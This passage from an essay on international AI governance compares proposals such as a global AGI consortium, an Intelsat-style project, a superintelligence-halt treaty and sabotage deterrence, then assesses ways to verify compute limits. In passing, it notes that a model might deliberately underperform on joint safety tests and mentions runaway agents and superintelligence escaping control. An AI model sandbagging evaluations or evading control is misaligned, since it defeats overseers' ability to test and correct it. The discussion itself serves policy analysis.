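The criminals in the first case do not import anything, so the trade rules would affect only the country where the model was built. A developer that wanted foreign customers would have a reason to press its government for better rules, which might prevent later attacks but would not stop this one.

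In the second case the design has a large gap, because it covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues leave out systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They argue that arms control will be slower and that civilian rules could be a testing ground for it. Starting with civilian rules makes sense if the worst risks appear first in private companies, as they expect, but it leaves a ruler free to use his intelligence service to entrench himself. National laws are unlikely to fill the gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample. Governments often publish no rules for these fields, so outsiders can't tell whether any exist.

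Critics can also object that powerful states would dominate the organisation. Trager and colleagues partly accept this, since such states may not join without extra influence. They propose a board balanced between countries that develop frontier AI and countries that don't, with technical experts and civil society also represented. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor their firms, which would cost less than building their own regulator.

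### A shared research laboratory

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share equipment that none of them would want to pay for alone. Ho and colleagues sketch an AI Safety Project along the same lines. It would have its own engineers and computing power, and access to frontier models through agreements with their developers. Researchers would study how to make models more reliable and harder to misuse. The American and British governments, AI companies and civil-society groups would probably start the project, and other countries would join later. Ho and colleagues do not say how members would vote, but at CERN each member state has one vote on the governing council.

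CERN is a poor model for an AI laboratory that has to keep secrets. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, which suits research that won't soon produce weapons or products. An AI laboratory would often have to withhold results, because a study of how a model's safeguards fail also shows people how to break them. CERN also leads its field, while an AI laboratory would have to compete for staff with much richer companies. CERN's annual budget is less than two billion Swiss francs, a small fraction of what Anthropic raised in its November share sale.

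Ho and colleagues raise the main objection to a separate laboratory themselves. Safety researchers may do their best work beside the people who build the models, and moving them could leave companies with less expertise when they need it most. Ho and colleagues propose letting researchers hold posts in both places. They also expect companies to hesitate before handing over models, since a visitor could copy the weights. Some research, such as designing tests, only requires sending requests to a model, but studying its inner workings requires the weights.

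This laboratory would help the hospitals a little by finding weaknesses in models and sharing defences, but it could not take the model away from the criminals, and it would have no authority over the entrenched government. But it would also create little new power to abuse, unless it came to store every company's best models, which the host government could then seize all at once.

### One developer for the whole world

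*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, goes much further than shared research and proposes a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud companies to block any training run outside the institution that used more than a set number of operations (the paper suggests 10^24). They would also track advanced chips and refuse to sell them to non-members or to members that broke the rules.

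The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. If it could not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Staff would work in separate groups on systems cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for leaks. All countries could join and share in benefits such as new medicines, but only selected researchers would see the most advanced work. Less powerful AI, such as software that reads medical scans, would stay legal everywhere.

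Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify voting rules or address political feasibility. They suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, though a neutral host could not defend the site against a great power that tried to seize what it held. Miotti helped write a second proposal, *Taking control* (2023), which claims that the consortium would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Whether the oversight was democratic would depend on the consortium's members. The moratorium could work only if China joined, and China's delegates would not answer to voters.

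Their historical examples are less helpful than they suggest:

- **The Montreal Protocol** phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It succeeded partly because manufacturers had substitutes to sell. Nobody yet has a provably safe model that can replace the ones people use.
- **The Manhattan Project** employed about 130,000 people, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as proof that a large project can keep a secret. But Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on its bomb designs, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.
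- **The TRIPS agreement** on patents is their example of sharing medicines. Its main effect was to make countries protect patents, and poorer countries had to fight for a clear right to make exceptions in a public-health emergency.

Under a worldwide monopoly, a non-member would struggle to buy the chips needed to build a powerful new model. That would help in the first test case, but less and less over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, which some criminals could afford. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the permitted size over time, so their ban would cover more and more ordinary research. They also assumed that models below the limit act under supervision and that people can largely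 control them. Given the agents of 2026, that assumption is much harder to defend for small but capable models.

The second case shows the danger of the design. If a leading member captured the consortium, its government would control the only advanced AI in the world, and employees who told the public would risk prison. Supporters reply that a few companies already develop this technology in secret, and that most countries would gain influence by joining. Many would, but a reckless company today still has rivals and is subject to courts and a government. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), written a month after the MAGIC paper, Miotti added protection for whistleblowers and plans for emergencies. These measures would help if whistleblowers had an independent body to report to.

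### A company owned by states

The philosopher William MacAskill starts from the risk of capture. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026), he argues that most of the gains come from having the project both hold a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and limit the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. He calls the note a work in progress and is not confident in every detail.

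MacAskill models his proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that Western governments founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. Its members paid for shares and voted in proportion to them. A small group of democracies would found the AGI project, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. They would split control of the chips and model weights among themselves so that no country could easily take over the whole project.

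In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought argues that Intelsat is a better comparison than CERN or the Manhattan Project, because people will probably use AGI mainly for business. Intelsat shows that governments can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value. It is also an example of a leading country accepting less control over time, since the American share of the votes fell from about 61% at the start to a cap of 40% under the permanent agreement of the 1970s.

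But the United States had a reason to share satellites that may not apply to AGI. A telephone link to France is useless without a ground station in France, so each new member made the network more valuable to the others. An American AGI project could work without foreign partners, though it would still need foreign chip-making equipment. The Soviet bloc stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network, Intersputnik. That did not harm the West, but a rival Chinese AGI project would defeat the purpose of a monopoly.

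A reader in the forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project with several member governments could stop the technology from spreading, and thought this alone might make the project undesirable. More members do mean more places to steal from. MacAskill's answer is strong security and split control, so that someone who steals from one country does not get everything.

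MacAskill's project would have much the same effect as MAGIC on criminals with a foreign model, though China would be more likely to be outside it. It would better constrain a president who wanted to use the project against domestic opponents, because he would need something that other countries held, which he would not need with a purely American project. This is a real check, but domestic surveillance does not require AGI, and the president would still have every ordinary model.

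### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Others want nobody to build the most powerful systems for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for such a halt, which could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to escape human control.

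An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and others with real influence over AI might join later. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The ten thousand chips that would reach the EU's threshold in 29 days would reach this one in about three. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.

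Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, an NVIDIA chip, outside a monitored site. At the same speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 16 chips do 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second together. They would take

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days,

to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. A small hidden group could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but it would need several hidden sites or great patience to break the ban. Better algorithms would make each of its operations count for more, so the agreement also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the rules harder to verify.

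The treaty would do more about non-members than most of the designs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They expect the coalition to attract most countries by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and to sanction those that refuse. If that failed, the coalition would disrupt the non-member's AI project. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book behind much of this campaign, likewise argues in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that a ban needs strict enforcement against any state that defies it.

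Even so, the criminals could keep attacking hospitals with existing models, because the treaty preserves access to current AI. But the halt would give hospitals time to repair their software before anyone builds a model that is better at hacking.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the current path carries more. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips, and officials would interview researchers to check for forbidden work. An entrenched government could use those powers against scientists it disliked, and it would also sit on the council meant to supervise it. Supporters reply that a halt would deny every ruler the more capable systems that could replace an army or a civil service. That argument is fairly strong, but a halt would still leave rulers with today's surveillance tools.

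Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal and founded the campaign group Control AI, also argued for a ban in a June 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion, "We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence". The magazine then ran a reply. "The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence" accepts that advanced AI needs regulation but considers runaway superintelligence a familiar theme from science fiction. This is the main objection to the treaty, which is hard to justify if the danger is imaginary.

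Scher and colleagues answer that certainty isn't necessary. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. Governments regulate nuclear power to guard against much smaller risks. This is a good reason to prepare for a halt, but the argument depends on the 10% figure, which nobody can measure the way engineers measure reactor failures.

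Arms-control treaties are the usual precedent, and they have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, and the convention had no inspectors to detect it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading nuclear powers keep their weapons, but the proposed AI treaty would require the United States to give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among its drawbacks. It would also ban something that nobody has built. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A chemist can recognise nerve gas, but from outside, training a medical model may look the same as training a model that is better at hacking.

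### Deterrence without a body

If governments can't agree on a body, they might still restrain each other by threats. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes such an arrangement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival approaching dominance through AI would sabotage the project, probably by a cyberattack. Each side would know that the other could do this, so neither would try for dominance. Each government would decide for itself, without an international institution, and only those able to carry out sabotage would have any influence.

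The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive. The comparison fails on timing. A nuclear power could detect a launch within minutes and strike back even after being hit. Under the AI version, a state has to act before its rival finishes, without knowing how close the rival is. If it waits too long, it may lose the ability to act, so it has a reason to strike early on weak evidence. Destroying a data centre is also less final than destroying a missile, because a copy of the model's weights can survive elsewhere.

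Critics conclude that this could start the war it is meant to prevent. The July attack on Hugging Face adds to the worry, because if a swarm of runaway American agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might take it for deliberate sabotage and respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) replies that it describes a situation that may soon exist and does not call for attacks, much as Cold War analysts studied nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. It argues that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage one another, so they should agree on how to keep the threats stable. This is a fair reply in part, but a threat deters only if the other side thinks it might be carried out.

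The threat of sabotage means little to criminals using a finished model, because they have no large project to sabotage, though it might persuade the state that shelters them to act. A rival state would sabotage the entrenched government's project only if it felt threatened itself, and it has little reason to care what a foreign ruler does to his own citizens. The ruler could even use the threat to justify more secrecy at home.

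### Votes, split custody and the right to leave

The designs that would do most to keep new dangerous models from outsiders also concentrate power most.

| Design | Criminals with a non-member's model | A leading member that entrenches itself | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | No right to inspect | Permitted uses pass; a great power can veto penalties | The board, modestly |
| Certification | Slow commercial pressure | State security AI is exempt | Countries with large markets |
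| Shared laboratory | Better defences | No effect | Hardly anyone, unless it stores many models |
| Sole developer or state-owned company | Harder to build new models; old ones remain | Far worse if it captures the project; split control helps | Whoever controls the project |
| Halt | Strong against new large models; old ones remain | Denies it stronger tools; adds powers to search and question | The United States, China and their security agencies |
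| Deterrence | Little effect | Only if rivals feel threatened | States able to carry out sabotage |

The designers have three main ways of limiting that power. Voting rules are the most familiar, but they protect members from each other better than they protect a member's citizens. With 52% of the votes, the United States would win every decision that needed a simple majority. A two-thirds rule would stop it from acting alone, because it would need almost 15 more percentage points from its allies. But the other members would have only 48%, so they could never pass anything against it under either rule. A two-thirds rule would also let any member with more than a third of the votes block a measure aimed at itself. The simplest remedy is to bar a member from voting on its own case, though a powerful country might refuse to join on those terms.

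A council of the United States and China would have the same weakness. If every decision needed both countries, each could stop the other from misusing the halt treaty. But neither would have much reason to object if the other used AI against its own people, and countries outside the council could not object. Trager and colleagues suggest that the board of their organisation elect its staff for limited terms, with quotas for each region. This would make the organisation harder for one country to capture, but would not give it any more power to discipline a large one.

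Split custody can work even when a government ignores a vote. Suppose five countries each hold part of the key to an encrypted model, and any three parts unlock it. No single ruler could then start the model, and a thief would have to steal parts from three governments. Requiring all five parts would make abuse harder still, but it would let one government block the model's use in an emergency. The protection is weaker once the model is running, because the unlocked weights then sit in a data centre in one country, whose soldiers could seize them. Members would therefore have to divide the chips among themselves too, as MacAskill proposes.

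A right to leave lets a country escape a body that others have captured, but it also lets the strongest member leave with what it has learned. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it just before it took effect. In 2003 it left with immediate effect, claiming that the 1993 notice had already used up the period, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Trager and colleagues would deter countries from leaving by denying any country that gave up its certificate access to its partners' markets. They concede that if one key market left, others could follow and the system could collapse. The right to leave is less useful to a small country. Kenya, for example, could resign from any of these bodies, but it would still need chips that the remaining members control.

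## Whether states can check each other's promises

A country can leave an agreement openly, or stay in and cheat. Rivals who don't trust each other may still keep an agreement if each would see the other cheating in time to respond. If neither can tell, each has to assume the other is cheating. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty to halt superintelligence therefore depends on verification.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. New ways of checking missiles helped make the treaty possible. Detecting a violation lets a government respond, but it doesn't make the other side stop. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty. It failed to change Russia's behaviour and withdrew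 in 2019.

### What states would have to check

Governments might promise to limit large training runs, to test dangerous models before release, or not to use AI against their own citizens. Large training runs are the easiest to check because they need thousands of chips for months, along with buildings, electricity and staff. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task into four claims that an inspector has to confirm:

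- The developer really did the work it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- The developer's known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The developer has no hidden data centres.

A cheat will look for the weakest of the four checks, so the whole system is only about as strong as that one.

Promises about release are harder to check. Anyone with a finished model can copy it to a few drives and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. An inspector could confirm that a declared model had passed its tests, but might miss a secret copy that an intelligence service used for hacking. Baker and colleagues limit their methods mainly to large-scale use, and concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when used on a small scale.

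A state's use of AI against its own citizens is the hardest use to check. Police can search camera footage on ordinary computers, and outsiders can't tell from looking at the computers what they are being used for. Foreign inspectors would have to read police files, which would give them information about the people they were meant to protect. Harack and colleagues find a similar problem with AI-enabled weapons, where secrecy would keep verification "limited" even after five years of serious effort.

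### Counting chips and finding data centres

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that work without the inspected state's consent from those that need access or special hardware. Counting chips needs some cooperation, mostly from companies. Because so few firms make advanced chips, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

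Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

A seller can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective and not invasive, though export officials don't use it yet and it can't locate chips in a warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart,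 2025) warns that an owner could tamper with a chip to fake its location. A simpler test is to ask a buyer to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which a smuggler who has sold them can't do.

Counting chips reveals where they are and who owns them, which is less sensitive than the models on them. Baker and colleagues point out that even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), a White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government has disputed the allegations.

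Satellites can observe data centres without permission, but they show only the outside of buildings. They already work well for large sites. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips need, and missed every one below that size. Small sites are harder to identify because the main clue is cooling equipment, and a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A set of 100 chips fits in a shipping container. According to Scher and Thiergart, satellites are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

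Electricity records can reveal a building that draws the same power day and night, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power this way. This method works today if the electricity company cooperates. The records expose more than a satellite does, because they also show how much power other industries use.

### Inspectors and records kept by the hardware

On-site inspectors can check serial numbers against a declared list. Avellar and Grunewald consider this highly effective, but invasive and expensive. Export-control inspectors already use this method, and an American criminal case shows how it can fail. Prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The company's co-founder, who is among those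 charged, has pleaded not guilty. Inspectors can make this deception harder by checking that the machines run.

Even a working chip doesn't show an inspector what it is computing, and an inspector who examined the computation directly could steal the developer's methods. Records kept by the hardware are meant to solve both problems. The system that Harack and colleagues propose would work roughly like this:

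1. During training, the chips or separate devices on the network record short codes calculated from the data and software. The codes don't reveal the data, but they would no longer match if someone changed it.
2. The developer later loads the real data into a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes and test whether the work followed the rules.
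4. Only the result leaves the building, which could be as short as "pass" or "fail".

If this worked, the inspected state would expose almost nothing, but nobody has built the full system. Security features inside chips also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a report by Intel that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. If a flaw can't be repaired, the chips may need replacing, and four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

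Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still need a way to tell from these records whether the work was allowed. Power meters could help show whether a site did more work than it declared, but they are imprecise. With a 3% margin of error, a declared site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 3,000.

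Such records have drawn interest in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

### Joint tests and whistleblowers

Joint testing can show whether a declared model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, but it can't find models a state has hidden, and a model might deliberately do badly on the test. The developer may also have to reveal its model's weaknesses, and the tester's questions may reveal what its weapons experts know. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests with Anthropic, so the method partly works between willing partners. China and the United States are further behind. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported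 in mid-November that the two countries planned to discuss sharing test methods, and that their channel for AI incidents was not yet operational.

Whistleblowers can report any kind of violation, including hidden data centres and surveillance. They may also reveal unrelated secrets, though inspectors can reduce that risk by agreeing on a narrow set of questions. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing one of the methods most ready to use because it needs no new technology. They suggest regular meetings between inspectors and staff, so that a government can't easily stop people from talking.

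Relying on insiders to report violations works better when more people know about them. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 13% with 200 people (0.99^200) and about 82% with 20. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, though automated research would need fewer people. Fear of prison could also keep everyone quiet, and this is most likely in the countries where outsiders most need the information.

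### How long a hidden site would need

Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations. A chip capable of 10^15 operations a second might achieve 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10^14. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip would do about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time. The banned run would therefore need

10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips.

At about one kilowatt per chip, that is a 32-megawatt site, which satellites should find. A hidden site with 3,000 chips would need only about 3 megawatts and might escape notice, but it would take

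10^26 ÷ (3,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 83 million seconds,

or about 960 days. For more than two and a half years, everyone involved would have to keep quiet.

More efficient training methods shorten that time because they need fewer operations to produce an equally capable model. The table shows how many days the same model would take to train.

| Chips | With today's methods | With half the operations | With a quarter | With a tenth |
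|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 90 | 45 | 23 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 289 | 145 | 72 | 29 |
| 3,000 | 965 | 482 | 241 | 96 |

If the number of operations needed for training halved every year, the time the hidden site needs would fall from 965 days to 241 in two years. Ho and colleagues cite estimates of falling training costs that suggest a faster pace, though cheaper chips may explain part of the fall. Governments could lower the treaty's limit to keep up, but they would then have to find smaller sites.

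Promises are harder to check when a state deliberately hides its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a site with 100,000 would be hard to hide. Even with today's methods, 10,000 chips could finish the banned run in under ten months.

### Could the checks be ready soon enough?

Harack and colleagues think that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design and install separate monitoring devices within months, while new security features inside chips would take years. They already assume that developers can train large models across many small sites and that methods improve quickly, so their estimates are less optimistic than they may look. But they also assume that governments want verification to work.

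Technology for checking such promises has received little money so far. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one promising type of device, and an expected $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. Together, these sums are less than 0.02% of what Anthropic raised in its November share sale. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they found, but warn that many of the technologies are unbuilt or untested.

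amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US &amp; China*, argues that verification is possible and would let both countries slow down without naive trust. amodo builds such tools, so it has an interest in saying so. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more cautious about the diplomacy. It expects a process of at least one to two years that produces several flexible arrangements instead of one arms-control treaty, partly because Beijing has no clearly empowered body to evaluate frontier AI. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with American and Chinese authors, also conclude that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

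Much of the disagreement depends on when the danger will arrive. If it is as close as Amodei fears, a five-year programme would be too late, and governments would have to rely on satellites, chip records, inspectors and informants. Those tools could probably support a limit on the largest training runs. They would be inadequate for Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which bans training runs above 10^24 operations, because 3,000 hidden chips could reach that limit in less than ten days.

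If the danger is further away, early work on monitoring devices would give governments more choices later. Baker and colleagues think verification could give governments time to understand new models and prepare defences before others can build such models, but they don't expect it to hold back a given capability forever.

### When monitoring becomes surveillance

Some of these methods would also help a government monitor its citizens. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes software that would scan all conversations with AI models for signs of forbidden research. A ruler could change the search terms to look for critics. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing better lie detectors for a similar reason, even though these would make interviews with staff more reliable.

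If chips run only approved work, whoever controls the approvals could shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, monitoring only large clusters, and letting as little information as possible leave them. These safeguards could restrain an international inspectorate, but a government could install the same equipment at home without them. Foreign inspectors could report this only if the treaty let them look for it, and a government planning to do it would have good reason to reject that provision.

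More efficient training would also make it harder to leave small users alone. As long as a dangerous model needs thousands of chips, inspectors can ignore most universities and small firms. If it needed only a hundred, inspectors would have to monitor many of these organizations too, and a government could cite its treaty obligations when asking them what they were doing.
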